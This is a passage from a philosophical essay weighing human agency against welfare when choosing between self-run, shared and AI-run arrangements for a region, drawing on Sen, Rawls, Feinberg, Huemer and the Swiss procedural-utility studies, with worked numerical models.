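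Another objection, which philosophers call a debunking argument, is that if people like control only because it has usually led to good results, their liking it is no evidence that it has intrinsic value. Matthew Silverstein gave a hedonist version in 2000, in which the pursuit of pleasure forms all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. According to the encyclopedia, his version assumes that people are ultimately motivated only by pleasure, and their refusal to plug in looks like a counterexample to that assumption.

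The more general version doesn't need that assumption, and it should lower anyone's confidence. But it also counts against the value of pleasure. People enjoy sweet food because sugar kept their ancestors alive, and if a useful origin discredits what we like, it discredits this enjoyment too. The hedonist can answer that people learn toothache is bad by having a toothache, without needing an intuition. I think this answer gives the case for pleasure a real advantage.

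Nobody can check the value of real control in the same way, because the machine also supplies the feeling of control. But the toothache shows only that pain is bad, which leaves open whether other things matter too.

There is evidence that people will accept lower expected winnings in order to decide for themselves, but it doesn't settle whether agency matters apart from its results either, since an old habit could produce the same behaviour. It makes sense to give intuitions about agency some weight but discount them, most heavily in cases far from ordinary life, such as living for decades with a machine that reliably runs your affairs better than you could, which nobody has yet done.

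### When the process counts as part of the outcome

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that people's preferences can depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. In his best-known example, a guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair and would be delighted if the host insisted that she take it, but she won't rush to claim it herself. Sen calls the end state alone, with the guest in the chair, a *culmination outcome*, and the end state together with the process that led to it a *comprehensive outcome*.

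The guest may be worried about what the others will think of her, which would be another hidden result. But she might hold back even if nobody would ever know, because she thinks it wrong to grab the best seat. Either way, the example gives limited support to the case for leaving more decisions to humans, because the process matters to her and she is happier when somebody else decides.

One can reply to the whole test by appealing to comprehensive outcomes, which include how a result came about. The villagers' bridge and the machine's bridge are then different outcomes, and someone can judge everything by outcomes while preferring the first. This is correct, but it doesn't rescue the purely instrumental view. Anyone who includes agency in the outcome because she values it is still counting A under another name, and she still has to say how much weight it gets.

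The rewriting also carries a risk, because a theory that can add any feature of the process to the outcome can fit any choice, so it can't explain why people chose as they did. The economists Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, accept that everything people value may be called an outcome. They keep process separate for the same reason that economists speak of transaction costs, which are like any other costs but became easier to study once they had a name. The regional table has separate columns for W and A for a similar reason.

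Who makes a decision can matter even when the decision is excellent. The essay *The Solved World* imagines a superintelligence that manages human life in complete good faith, and compares it to a generous master who never punishes his slave. She is still a slave, because her comfort depends on his goodwill. On this view, the relationship itself causes the loss, so better results cannot repair it. It would not help for the system to set aside some areas for people to run themselves, because these would be "managed spaces within a managed world".

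The comparison is persuasive about slavery, but residents who can dismiss the system are more like the players with a coach in Bales's example. The point about managed spaces also depends on who manages them. If a region's residents vote to keep schools under human control, a machine did not grant them that freedom. So the slave's case supports keeping the power to say no, which is one part of agency, but gives much less support to doing the work oneself.

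### Procedural utility in Switzerland

Frey and his co-authors use "procedural utility" to mean the well-being people get from the processes they live under, apart from the results. Their most direct evidence comes from Switzerland, where some cantons (the country's 26 regions) give citizens much more say through referendums and initiatives than others. Foreign residents live with the resulting policies but cannot vote. If direct democracy made people happier only by producing better policies, citizens and foreigners should gain about equally.

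In a survey of more than 6,000 residents, both citizens and foreigners reported greater life satisfaction in cantons with stronger participation rights, after adjustments for income, employment and other characteristics. The effect was about three times as large for citizens. If the foreigners' gain reflects better policies, about two-thirds of the citizens' gain comes from having the right to take part. Frey and Stutzer (2004) add in *Beyond Outcomes* that having this right seemed to raise satisfaction, while using it did not. People may like knowing they can vote even if they usually don't.

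The comparison works only if policies benefit citizens and foreigners equally. Frey and Stutzer assume that cantons do not systematically favour citizens, and acknowledge this as a limit of their method. Citizens may also value the vote because it will let them protect their interests later, which is an instrumental reason.

Culture is a bigger problem. German-speaking cantons tend to have the strongest participation rights, and people in different language communities may differ in how satisfied they are, or in how they answer questions about satisfaction. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) took language into account in newer data and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction. A cultural difference could even produce the gap between citizens and foreigners, since many foreigners did not grow up in the local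 culture.

*Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2011) used a method better suited to comparing people grouped within 26 cantons, and also found no substantial effect of direct democracy on happiness. It found some evidence that direct democracy makes people more satisfied with how democracy works. That effect came from the frequent use of votes rather than the formal right to them, which is nearly the reverse of Frey and Stutzer's finding. The Swiss evidence for procedural utility is therefore weak.

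These surveys measure satisfaction, which belongs under W. Better satisfaction surveys would therefore not settle the main question, which is whether a resident's vote would have any value if having it made her no happier.

### Three ways agency could count

If agency still has value when all the results are equal, that value could take at least three forms, which lead to different decisions.

In the first model, the value of an outcome is the sum of its welfare and its agency. A point of agency therefore adds as much value to a rich region as to a poor one.

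On the second view, an outcome has its full value only if people helped to bring it about, so prosperity that simply arrives counts for less. Agency is therefore worth little if there is hardly any welfare whose value it can increase.

In the third model, agency is part of welfare, so a person who loses it is worse off even if she feels no different. Sen's discussion of fasting and starving suggests this view. Anyone who holds it can still use the regional table, as long as they don't count agency twice.

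The third model differs from the others mainly in who is worse off when agency is lost. On this model, agency is part of a resident's own good, so she can reasonably trade some of it for better health. If its value were separate from anyone's welfare, the region could become worse in one respect without any resident being worse off, which many people find hard to accept. But the third model doesn't specify how agency combines with the other parts of a good life, so it can lead to the same calculations as either of the others.

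A simple formula for the second model is V = W × (0.5 + A/200), where V is the overall value of a plan. All the welfare counts when people have full agency, and half of it counts when they have none. The one-half is an invented figure, like the numbers in the table.

| Plan | W | Share of welfare that counts | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-run | 70 | 0.9 | 63 |
| Shared | 80 | 0.8 | 64 |
| AI-run | 85 | 0.6 | 51 |

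The shared plan scores highest, by a small margin. If its welfare were below 78.75, the self-run plan would score higher. The AI-run plan scores far lower than both because, although its welfare is 5 points higher than the shared plan's, only 60% of it counts, compared with 80%. Handing over the last private decisions would lower V from 51 to about 42.6, even though welfare would rise to 85.1.

The extra welfare needed to make up for lost agency also rises as people become better off. To match the shared plan, the AI-run plan must offer a third more welfare, because 0.8 is a third more than 0.6. With the shared plan's welfare at 80, the AI-run plan needs 106.7, or 26.7 points more. If progress doubled the shared plan's welfare to 160, the AI-run plan would need 213.3, or 53.3 points more. Under the additive model, the extra welfare needed stays the same. For example, if a point of agency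 were worth a quarter of a point of welfare, 10 points of welfare would make up for the 40 points of agency lost between the two plans in either case. The choice of model therefore matters more as AI makes people better off.

Research on procedures offers a little evidence for choosing between the conditional and additive models. If the conditional model is right, we would expect people to care more about how a result came about when the result is good. Frey and colleagues report that people in lawsuits tend to mind an unfair procedure most when they lose, which is the opposite. Among British workers, having a say over pay raised satisfaction with it by about as much for high earners as for low earners, which fits the additive model better. But people's satisfaction is an imperfect guide to what is valuable. A fair procedure can also leave a loser with nobody to blame but herself, which makes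 the comparison harder to interpret.

The formula also has a defect when welfare is negative, meaning that life is worse than nothing. More agency then lowers V, which implies that a miserable population would be better off with no control over its affairs. Few people would accept that, so anyone using the formula should apply it only to lives worth living.

Even in the conditional model, enough extra welfare can outweigh any loss of agency. If the other plans stay the same, the AI-run plan ranks first once its welfare exceeds 106.7. Because half of all welfare counts regardless of agency, doubling welfare always makes up for losing agency completely. A stricter version, V = W × A/100, removes that guarantee. Under it, the self-run plan scores 56, the shared plan 48 and the AI-run plan 17, and the AI-run plan would need welfare above 280 to rank first. If its agency score, A, fell to zero,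 no amount of welfare would put it first.

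## Decide whether agency outranks any gain in welfare

Even if welfare is multiplied by agency, a plan that leaves people very little agency can still rank first by offering enough welfare. Giving agency absolute priority rules that out.

A lexical ranking works like the order of words in a dictionary. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, and later letters matter only when the earlier ones match. In the regional case, one plan ranks above another if it has higher agency (A), or if the two have equal agency and it has higher welfare (W). The self-run plan therefore comes first, then the shared plan, then the AI-run plan, which would stay last even if its welfare were 10,000.

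This rule is probably stricter than most of its supporters want. If a fourth plan raised A from 80 to 81 and cut W from 70 to 5, the region would have to adopt it. Two plans will also rarely have exactly the same A, so welfare would almost never affect the choice. The rule would forbid a scanner that spared thousands of patients a painful test if the scanner gave radiologists slightly less to do and so lowered A by a hundredth of a point.

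### Strong and weak superiority

Agency could outrank welfare in a less sweeping way. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) defines two relations between goods. One good is *strongly superior* to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other. It is *weakly superior* if some number of units of it, perhaps a large number, is better than any number of units of the other.

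Suppose we compare days on which a person runs her own life with evenings of excellent machine-made entertainment. If the days are strongly superior, one of them is worth more than a million evenings. If they are only weakly superior, she could reasonably give up a day, or even a month, for enough entertainment, but some longer period of self-direction, perhaps forty years, would be worth more than any amount of it. Weak superiority seems closer to what people usually mean when they call their freedom priceless, since the same people will let a travel agent plan their holidays.

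Most pairs of goods stand in neither relation. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen. Adding enough days in Copenhagen would normally change her mind. Goods are called Archimedean when enough of the less preferred one can always outweigh a given amount of the other. The name comes from a property of numbers: any positive number, however small, will exceed any other if added to itself enough times.

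The same distinction applies to the columns of the regional table. A is strongly superior to W if any rise in A, even from 60 to 60.1, is better than any change in W. It is weakly superior if some rise in A, such as from 20 to 60, is better than any change in W. A resident who thinks A is only weakly superior could accept losing 20 points of agency for better hospitals and still refuse to lose another 40 for any gain in welfare. She would choose the shared plan, which strict priority rules out.

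### Rawls's priority of liberty

The American philosopher John Rawls brought lexical ranking into modern moral philosophy with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His first principle of justice gives everyone the same basic liberties, including the vote and freedom of speech and conscience. His second principle concerns opportunities, income and wealth. The first principle has priority, so a society may restrict a basic liberty only to protect liberty, not for economic gains.

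Rawls applied this priority in full only once a society is well enough off for its members to make effective use of their liberties, a condition people often leave out. A poorer society may limit some liberties if it must do so to reach that point. He reasoned partly that as people become richer, further wealth matters less to them compared with the freedom to shape their own lives. This fits the choice about AI well, because AI could make people much richer, and a region with a welfare of 70 has presumably met the condition already.

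But the reasoning doesn't quite establish absolute priority. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... both shrink towards zero, but the first sum never exceeds 2, while the second eventually exceeds any number. If the value of extra welfare shrinks as in the second sum, enough welfare still outweighs any liberty. Rawls would need it to shrink as in the first, and the observation that money matters less to the rich doesn't show which way it shrinks.

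He also argued, without relying on wealth, that people have a fundamental interest in being able to form and revise their aims. Someone who gives up the freedom to reconsider may be unable to reverse that choice later, as they could if they had given up only money. This is probably the best reason for treating one part of agency as special. Like the case of the well-treated slave, though, it mainly supports keeping the power to say no. Residents could keep every basic liberty on Rawls's list while machines did nearly all the skilled work.

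### Feinberg's sovereign individual

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a more personal kind of absolutism in *Harm to Self* (1986). He opposed hard paternalism, which means coercing competent adults for their own good when their choices are voluntary. He thought each person is sovereign over her own life as a country is over its territory. In *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005), Heidi Malm explains that for Feinberg it makes no difference if the harm is great and the coercion needed to prevent it is slight, because "sovereignty is an all or nothing concept".

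Feinberg compares a person to a country, which doesn't lose the right to govern itself when a neighbour could govern it better. If skill at running a life gave someone authority over it, a sufficiently wise adviser would be entitled to take over anyone's life, and AI systems may soon be wiser advisers than any person has had. The comparison is attractive because Feinberg can use it to explain why their skill would give them no such right, without claiming that people always know best.

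The usual alternative is to weigh the interference against the harm it prevents. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, argues that rights protect interests, and that a violation can damage an interest a lot or, as when someone takes a spare shirt button, hardly at all. A seat belt law takes away far less self-direction than a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice, though both override people for their own good. Arneson considers it "fanaticism" to insist on the right when the interference is tiny and the harm it prevents is enormous.

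Immanuel Kant held that people should not commit suicide to escape pain, because doing so exchanges their capacity to reason and choose for a mere benefit. In another case, Arneson describes a dying patient in severe pain that drugs cannot relieve. She can still do a few crossword puzzles, so she retains some of that capacity. If it outranked every other good, she would have to endure months of agony to preserve it. Arneson concludes that the capacity has great but finite value, which shrinks as a person can do less with it. A defender of absolute priority could probably answer this only by giving priority to some kinds of agency, and would then have to specify which.

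Arneson also objects that a ban on paternalism favours people who are good at choosing. Those who choose badly, often because of their genes or upbringing, stand to gain most from well-designed interference. He calls Feinberg's view "an ideology of the good choosers". He proposes instead that people have a duty to make something worthwhile of their lives, which could sometimes justify coercion. *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005) objects that this proposal needs an "ideal-regarding" concept of interests, in which a person's good depends partly on an ideal of how to live, not only on what she wants. This is a real drawback, especially if a machine were to apply the ideal.

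Even if Feinberg is right, his view doesn't rank the self-run plan first or give anyone a reason to maximise A. He thinks a sovereign person may give up nearly any of her rights, including rights over her own future, if she does so voluntarily enough. Residents who want a machine to run their private affairs may therefore have one, and forcing them to keep making the decisions would violate their sovereignty. Unwilling residents would have a strong complaint against a region that imposed AI management on their private lives.

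### Outranking a reason and excluding it

Absolute priority can also mean that welfare doesn't count at all in certain decisions. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, distinguishes this from agency merely outranking welfare. If agency *outranks* welfare, welfare still breaks ties, so given two plans with an A of 80, the region should choose the one with a W of 90 over the one with a W of 70. If agency *excludes* welfare, the extra 20 points give the region no reason to prefer the first plan.

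A rule that excludes a reason normally excludes it only for some actions. The region might count better health as a reason to offer residents an AI doctor, but not as a reason to force one on them. Grill reads Feinberg as holding this kind of view, in which a person's liberty excludes her own good as a reason for coercing her but doesn't exclude the good of others.

Exclusion also allows combinations of judgments that a ranking cannot. Preventing harm to a bystander can outweigh my neighbour's liberty, and preventing grave harm to my neighbour can outweigh preventing a slight harm to the bystander. A ranking would then imply that preventing grave harm to my neighbour can outweigh her liberty too. Exclusion doesn't imply this, because her own good is not a permissible reason for restricting her liberty.

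Grill thinks exclusion is still a mistake, and adapts an example from Mill to show why. A woman is about to cross a bridge. She is calm, intelligent and well informed, and she wants to live. Onlookers who have studied the same facts more carefully are convinced that the bridge will collapse. They can stop her, but if her own good is an excluded reason, they shouldn't. Grill finds this plainly wrong. The rule would let them stop her if any serious mistake, such as hers about the bridge, made a choice involuntary, but it would then protect very few choices from a system that knows more than people do.

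Many readers will want the onlookers to shout a warning first, which would let the woman decide knowing the facts. This is often the better answer when one party knows more than the other. The example therefore counts against exclusion only when there is no time to explain, or when she hears the explanation and still gets it wrong.

### A chain of small losses

The *sequence argument* is meant to show that enough of a lesser good can match any greater good if small steps connect the two. Imagine a year in which a woman makes every important decision in her life, then one in which she makes slightly fewer, and so on for twenty steps, ending with a year of comfortable passivity. Each year is only slightly worse than the last, so more time at the lower level should make up for the difference. If two years at each level are at least as good as one year at the level above, then one year at the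 first level can be matched by two at the second, four at the third, and, after twenty steps, a little over a million years of passivity.

The argument assumes *independence*, under which one part is at least as good as another if and only if swapping it in never makes any whole worse. This allows each year in a long life to be exchanged for two slightly worse ones. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that, given independence and a complete and consistent ranking, if the first good in such a chain is strongly superior to the last, some good in the chain must be strongly superior to the next. The defender of agency therefore has to identify two slightly different levels of control such that no amount of life at the lower level could make up for a single year at the higher one. Strict priority in the regional case implies a break of this kind at every step, even from 80 to 79.9.

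Independence also rules out the middle position, on which enough entertainment can match a day of self-direction but no amount can match forty years of it. Suppose that 100 evenings of entertainment are at least as good as one day of self-direction. By independence, we can replace the days in any collection one by one, each with 100 evenings, without making the collection worse. So 100,000 evenings are at least as good as 1,000 days, and any other number of days can be matched in the same way. If some number of days is better than any number of evenings, the supposition must therefore be false, and the same argument applies whatever number we use in place of 100. Given independence, then, weak superiority implies strong superiority, on which no number of evenings can match even one day.

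Without independence, the chain can break down gradually. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a deliberately artificial example with three goods whose first units are worth 5, 3 and 2. Each further unit of a good adds half as much value as the one before.

| Good | Value of one unit | Value of two units | Limit for any number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Second | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
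| Third | 2 | 3 | 4 |

One unit of the first good is worth 5, which is more than any amount of the third, whose total value never reaches 4. But enough of the second good beats one unit of the first, and enough of the third beats one unit of the second. The first good is therefore strongly superior to the third, even though no good is strongly superior to the next one in the sequence. Every value in the table is finite, so one can defend superiority without claiming that agency is infinitely valuable. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses this result to point out that the sequence argument is not valid against lexical views in general.

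Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove, however, that even without independence, if the first good in a chain is weakly superior to the last, some good in the chain is weakly superior to the next one. In the table this happens at both steps, since two units of the first good (7.5) beat any amount of the second, and two units of the second (4.5) beat any amount of the third. Leaving some pairs of goods unranked doesn't fully avoid the problem, because a similar result still holds. At some step, no amount of the next good is better than a certain amount of the one before it.

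How troubling this is depends on the good involved. It would be strange if enough pleasure of one intensity were better than any amount of slightly less intense pleasure. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that such results may be less troubling if welfare consists of a list of different goods, including achievements. Agency fits on such a list, and there are reasons to doubt that it satisfies independence. The decisions that make up a career or a marriage get much of their value from one another, so counting the loss one decision at a time misdescribes what a person would lose. The sequence argument is therefore strong against strict priority but fairly weak against the view that nothing could make up for losing a life's worth of agency.

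### The problem of risk

Every comparison so far depends on people knowing what they are giving up, but in practice nobody knows exactly how a decision will affect agency. A hospital that buys scheduling software might find ten years later that its staff can no longer run the wards without it. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks how likely a violation has to be before avoiding it takes priority over every benefit. He considers three answers and finds all three unacceptable.

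If the priority on agency rules out every action that might reduce someone's control over something, it forbids nearly everything, since almost any action has some tiny chance of doing so. If it rules out only actions that are certain to do so, it applies almost nowhere, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to set a limit on the risk between these extremes, so that large benefits can justify a risk below the limit but no benefit can justify a risk above it.

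Suppose the region sets the limit at 10% and is considering two AI systems, each with an independent 6% chance of permanently ending residents' control over some important decision. Each system has large benefits, so the region may buy each one whether or not it buys the other. The chance that neither goes wrong is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88.4%, so buying both carries a risk of about 11.6%, which the rule forbids. Huemer thinks it absurd that two acts could each be right regardless of the other, yet be wrong together.

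A lower risk for each act only postpones the difficulty:

| Independent risk of each act | Number of acts that takes the total risk above 10% |
|---|---|
| 6% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 106 |
| 0.01% | 1,054 |

A large region might make a thousand such decisions in a few years. Huemer's own example is a criminal court. Even if juries convict only when extremely sure of guilt, a country that holds millions of trials will almost certainly punish an innocent person.

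The region could apply the limit to the total risk instead. Whether it may buy a system would then depend on what it bought last year, and perhaps on what its neighbours bought. In Huemer's version, one jury could convict if it was 95% sure, while another might have to be 99% sure because it had already convicted somebody who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

Limiting the risk to each individual seems more promising, since a risk spread over many people needn't exceed anyone's limit. But Huemer describes a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. A 10% limit per person forbids shooting the man but permits destroying the city, because each inhabitant's risk is only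 10%.

Huemer concludes that the simplest way out is to give up lexical priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has some finite weight, a 6% chance of it has 6% of that weight. Suppose a violation is as bad as losing 100 points of welfare. Each purchase then has to bring at least 6 points to be worth its risk, and a second purchase doesn't suddenly become impossible to justify. The weight can be very large, so someone can still protect agency in all but extreme circumstances.

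### Ignoring negligible risks

Defenders of lexical priority have replied that some risks are too small to count. Lee-Stronach (2017) argues in *Moral priorities under risk* that lexical views can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations with help from decision theory. Martin Smith builds on that work in *How to Model Lexical Priority* and also finds a problem with it.

Both use separate scales for the higher and the lower good. If avoiding a death has priority over avoiding headaches, a death scores −1 on the first scale and a headache −1 on the second, and the second scale matters only when options tie on the first. This is better than treating a death as infinitely bad, which would make a 20% chance of death no worse than a 1% chance. With separate scales, a doctor can prefer the medicine that is less likely to kill the patient. But even a minute chance of death outweighs any number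 of headaches, so the risk of a fatal crash would rule out driving to the pharmacy for painkillers. Lee-Stronach therefore ignores sufficiently unlikely outcomes.

The drawback is that the answer can depend on how one describes the outcomes. Smith imagines 10 million identical pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, and a rule that ignores any outcome with a chance below 1 in 5 million. The chance of taking a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which counts. But the chance of taking any particular poisoned pill is only 1 in 10 million, so if each pill is a separate outcome, the rule ignores all ten. It also ignores every painkiller, which leaves nothing to evaluate. Lee-Stronach avoids that result by comparing each outcome's chance with that of the most likely one, but Smith shows that dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the verdict. A company selling an AI system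 could exploit this by listing a hundred separate ways for residents to lose control, each too unlikely to count.

Smith's solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes, those that would need a special explanation, rather than merely improbable ones. If a sober driver in a sound car has a fatal accident on a short trip, people will want to know what went wrong. If someone dies after picking a pill at random from a pile that contains poisoned ones, there is nothing further to explain. So the driver may ignore the risk, but the person picking a pill may not, however large the pile. Treating each poisoned pill as a separate outcome makes no difference, because picking any one of them is as normal as picking any other pill.

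This rule also has an advantage in Huemer's accumulation case. In Smith's system, the outcome that at least one of two things happens is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. So if two risks are each abnormal enough to ignore, they can also be ignored together, as long as neither makes the other less surprising. But the same holds for a thousand such risks. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one will happen is about 63%, and the region could still ignore it. Smith accepts that a probable outcome can count as negligible, and calls this prospect "troubling". He adds that people are entitled but not obliged to ignore such risks, and that they can set a stricter standard when the stakes are high.

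The test is hard to apply to AI systems. A system locking its users out because of sabotage needs an explanation, but software faults are so common that many failures need no explanation beyond the fact that software fails. The region could never ignore those failures, no matter how rare they became. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, identifies a more basic difficulty for all such models. If a benefit is large enough to outweigh a small risk of violating a duty, it seems that a larger benefit should be able to outweigh a larger risk.

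A limit on the total value of welfare, as in the example with three goods, avoids this difficulty. Suppose permanently losing control would be a loss of 50 units of value, and all possible gains in welfare together are worth less than 40. No gain could then justify a guaranteed loss of control, but a 6% risk of it is an expected loss of only 3, which a moderate gain could justify. The paradox of the two purchases also disappears, because the benefits of the second purchase are worth less once the region has those of the first. The drawback, as Smith points out, is that such limits value different people's well-being differently. Under such a limit, a headache matters less if many other people already have one, and a cure for the millionth patient is worth less than the same cure for the first.

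### When agency conflicts with agency

A region that gave agency absolute priority and could predict everything would still have to decide whose agency to protect. Illness and poverty reduce agency as well as welfare. In Arneson's account, Feinberg himself held that people need a minimum of certain goods to pursue almost any plan of life, such as health, mental sharpness, money and physical safety. Grill observes that almost any harm can reduce a person's autonomy to some extent. A treatment that restores sight therefore increases both agency and welfare, and someone who cares only about agency has reason to want very good hospitals, even if machines run them.

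The regional averages can hide this. Suppose the region has 1,000 residents. Under the self-run plan, 100 of them have illnesses that the region's doctors cannot treat, and each of these residents has an agency score of 8. The other 900 each score 88, so the average is 80. Under the shared plan, AI diagnosis makes the illnesses treatable and everyone scores 60. Under the AI-run plan, everyone scores 20.

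| Plan | Average A | Lowest A |
|---|---|---|
| Self-run | 80 | 8 |
| Shared | 60 | 60 |
| AI-run | 20 | 20 |

If the region gives priority to average agency, the self-run plan ranks first. If it gives priority to the person with the least agency, the shared plan ranks first, the AI-run plan second, and the self-run plan last. Both rules give agency absolute priority over welfare, so the region can't choose a plan just by deciding that agency outranks welfare.

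One person's agency can also limit another's. A surgeon who insists on operating by hand keeps using a demanding skill, but if a machine would have been safer, a patient may die and lose every choice she would have made. A head teacher with full control of a school leaves less control to the parents. Rawls deals with part of this problem by giving everyone the same basic liberties and allowing them to be restricted only for the sake of liberty. This works fairly well for votes, since everyone can have one, but less well for skilled work and positions of authority, which not everyone can have.

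The conflict can arise within a single life. Arneson describes young people who freely take up smoking, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. Under Feinberg's view, the young person's choice governs, and the older self must bear the consequences. A resident who permanently signs her affairs over to a machine exercises her agency once and gives up much of it afterwards. Forbidding her to sign would reduce her freedom today but could prevent a much greater loss of freedom over the next fifty years.

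Someone who gives agency absolute priority therefore has to compare a large loss of agency for a few people with a small loss for many, and a free choice now with the choices it rules out later. She can make these comparisons and still refuse to weigh agency against welfare, but she can no longer defend that refusal by saying that nobody may weigh agency at all.

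## Set a limited weight for agency

Comparing one resident's agency with another's already begins to quantify it. A limited-weight view goes further and puts agency and welfare on one scale. These views differ in the size of the weight and the shape of the scale, and either difference can change which plan ranks first.

### The same price for every point

The simplest formula is additive, V = W + wA, where *w* is the number of points of welfare that one point of agency is worth. A constant weight makes sense for someone who has no reason to think that control matters more to people who have little of it than to people who have a lot. It is also easy to criticise, because the weight is explicit.

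Moving from the shared plan to the AI-run plan gains 5 points of welfare and loses 40 of agency, so it is worthwhile only if *w* is below 5/40, or 0.125. Moving from the self-run plan to the shared plan gains 10 and loses 20, so it is worthwhile only if *w* is below 0.5. The AI-run plan is therefore best when *w* is below 0.125, the shared plan when it is between 0.125 and 0.5, and the self-run plan when it is above 0.5.

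| Weight *w* | Self-run | Shared | AI-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78 | 86 | **87** |
| 0.3 | 94 | **98** | 91 |
| 0.6 | **118** | 116 | 97 |

Two councillors could weight agency at 0.15 and 0.45 and still vote for the same plan, so even rough evidence about what people will give up to decide for themselves would be useful.

### Making the first points count most

If every point of agency has the same weight, a loss of 20 points counts the same whether a resident starts with a score of 80 or 20. The resident who starts at 80 might lose those points because machines take over the clinic's rota and the school's accounts. The resident who starts at 20 no longer chooses her friends or her dinner, which most people would think much worse.

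A curve can correct this. In V = W + B × A/(A + 20), the fraction rises quickly at first and then flattens. It is 0.5 when A is 20, 0.75 when A is 60 and 0.8 when A is 80. The value of agency can approach B but never reach it. The AI-run plan wins when B is below 20, the shared plan when B is between 20 and 200, and the self-run plan when B is above 200.

This formula differs from the constant weight in its diminishing returns, not its ceiling. Agency stops at 100, so a constant weight can never add more than 100*w* either. Diminishing returns favour the shared plan. It wins under the constant weight if full agency is worth between 12.5 and 50 points of welfare, and under the curve if full agency is worth between about 16.7 and 166.7. Someone who prizes agency highly can therefore accept the shared plan, because the 20 points of agency it gives up are the ones that add the least value. The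 next 40 add five times as much in total.

The 20 in the formula is also a choice. With it, a score of 20, roughly what residents keep when they decide only private matters, secures half of *B*. With 5 instead, private decisions secure 80% of *B*, and the shared plan wins only when *B* is between about 41 and 553. People who think most of the value of agency lies in friendship, cooking and free evenings should prefer 5, and will be harder to persuade to reject the AI-run plan.

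### A minimum that nobody may trade away

With an agency floor, the region instead rejects every plan that leaves agency below a set level, then chooses the remaining plan with the most welfare. If the floor is 50, the region rejects the AI-run plan and chooses the shared plan, which has 80 points of welfare against the self-run plan's 70. Any floor above 20 and up to 60 gives the same result.

The usual reason for a floor is that people need a certain amount of control to run their own lives at all, while control beyond that is more a matter of taste. Floors are also easier to legislate. A parliament can guarantee by law that residents may always dismiss the system that runs their hospitals, but it would struggle to enforce a rule about how many hip replacements each dismissal is worth.

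A region can also protect some rights from trade while letting people trade others. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier 2026) models an economy with highly autonomous AI systems in which each person's welfare depends partly on rights connected with autonomy. People can buy and sell some of these rights, while institutions assign or protect others. The protected rights are held fixed when testing whether an outcome could be improved without making anyone worse off, so a trade that gave them up for more goods would not count as an improvement. Most of the moral disagreement is about which rights belong in which group, and the model leaves that open.

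A floor on its own gives agency absolute priority below the floor and no weight above it. With a floor at 50, a plan with A50 and W10 ranks above one with A49 and W1,000. A plan with A50 and W80.1 also ranks above one with A100 and W80. Giving agency some weight above the floor fixes the second problem but not the first.

The result also depends on whose agency has to reach the floor. If 100 residents have illnesses that the region's doctors cannot treat, the self-run plan leaves them at 8, whatever the average. A floor of 50 for every resident would exclude that plan too, leaving only the shared plan.

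### When welfare keeps growing

Suppose *B* is 100, so that the shared plan scores 155 and the AI-run plan 135. If better machines raise the AI-run plan's welfare from 85 to 106, the AI-run plan wins. Even if it leaves residents with no agency, it wins once its welfare passes 155. A larger *B* changes these figures, but enough welfare still outweighs any bounded weight for agency, because losing all agency can lower a plan's score by only a fixed amount and welfare in the regional case has no ceiling.

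A larger weight may not even delay the change for long. Suppose welfare grows by 2% a year under the AI-run plan and by 1% a year under the shared plan, while agency stays the same. The AI-run plan overtakes the shared plan in year 18 if *B* is 100 and in year 82 if *B* is 1,000, so making agency ten times as important delays the change by 64 years.

Some people accept this. A weight is meant to let very large gains outweigh a loss, and if the machines could end nearly all disease and grief, refusing to hand over control would need a justification that the sick could accept. The calculation also doesn't justify giving up agency for the gains on offer now. Someone who sets *B* at 100 still rejects the AI-run plan at 85.

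Others think swamping refutes the limited weight. They wanted a reason for people to keep running their own lives however good the machines became, but a bounded weight would be outweighed once AI could improve outcomes enough, which is just when the choice would be most pressing. They may actually believe that agency is superior to welfare in one of the senses Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define, or that welfare counts for less when people had no part in producing it.

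The fault may instead lie in the W column. It is hard to say what a life with a welfare of 8,500 would be like, since the person living it would still have one body and 24 hours in a day. If welfare could never exceed 100, the AI-run plan could never beat the shared plan's present score by more than 20 points of welfare, and any *B* above 80 would protect the shared plan permanently. Welfare could have an upper limit without having a lower one, so the region could still give up a great deal of agency to end severe suffering.

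MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) warn in *Moral Uncertainty* that bounded theories, which put a ceiling on value, make the value of a decision depend oddly on facts about the past and have bizarre implications for anyone close to the bound. Setting a separate ceiling for each person, instead of one for everybody together, at least avoids valuing the millionth patient's cure less than the first's. An extra pleasure would then count for less only in a life that already had a great many, which is much more plausible.

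### One ceiling each, or one for everybody

The same distinction applies to agency. If each resident's agency can add at most a fixed amount to a plan's score, the size of the population doesn't affect which plan is chosen. Having ten million residents multiplies every plan's score by ten million, so their ranking stays the same.

Now suppose the ceiling applies to the whole region, so agency can never add more than 10,000 points however many people live there. With *n* residents, the total value of a plan is *n* × W + 10,000 × A/(A + 20), where W and A are still averages.

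| Residents | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | Self-run |
| 50 to 500 | Shared |
| More than 500 | AI-run |

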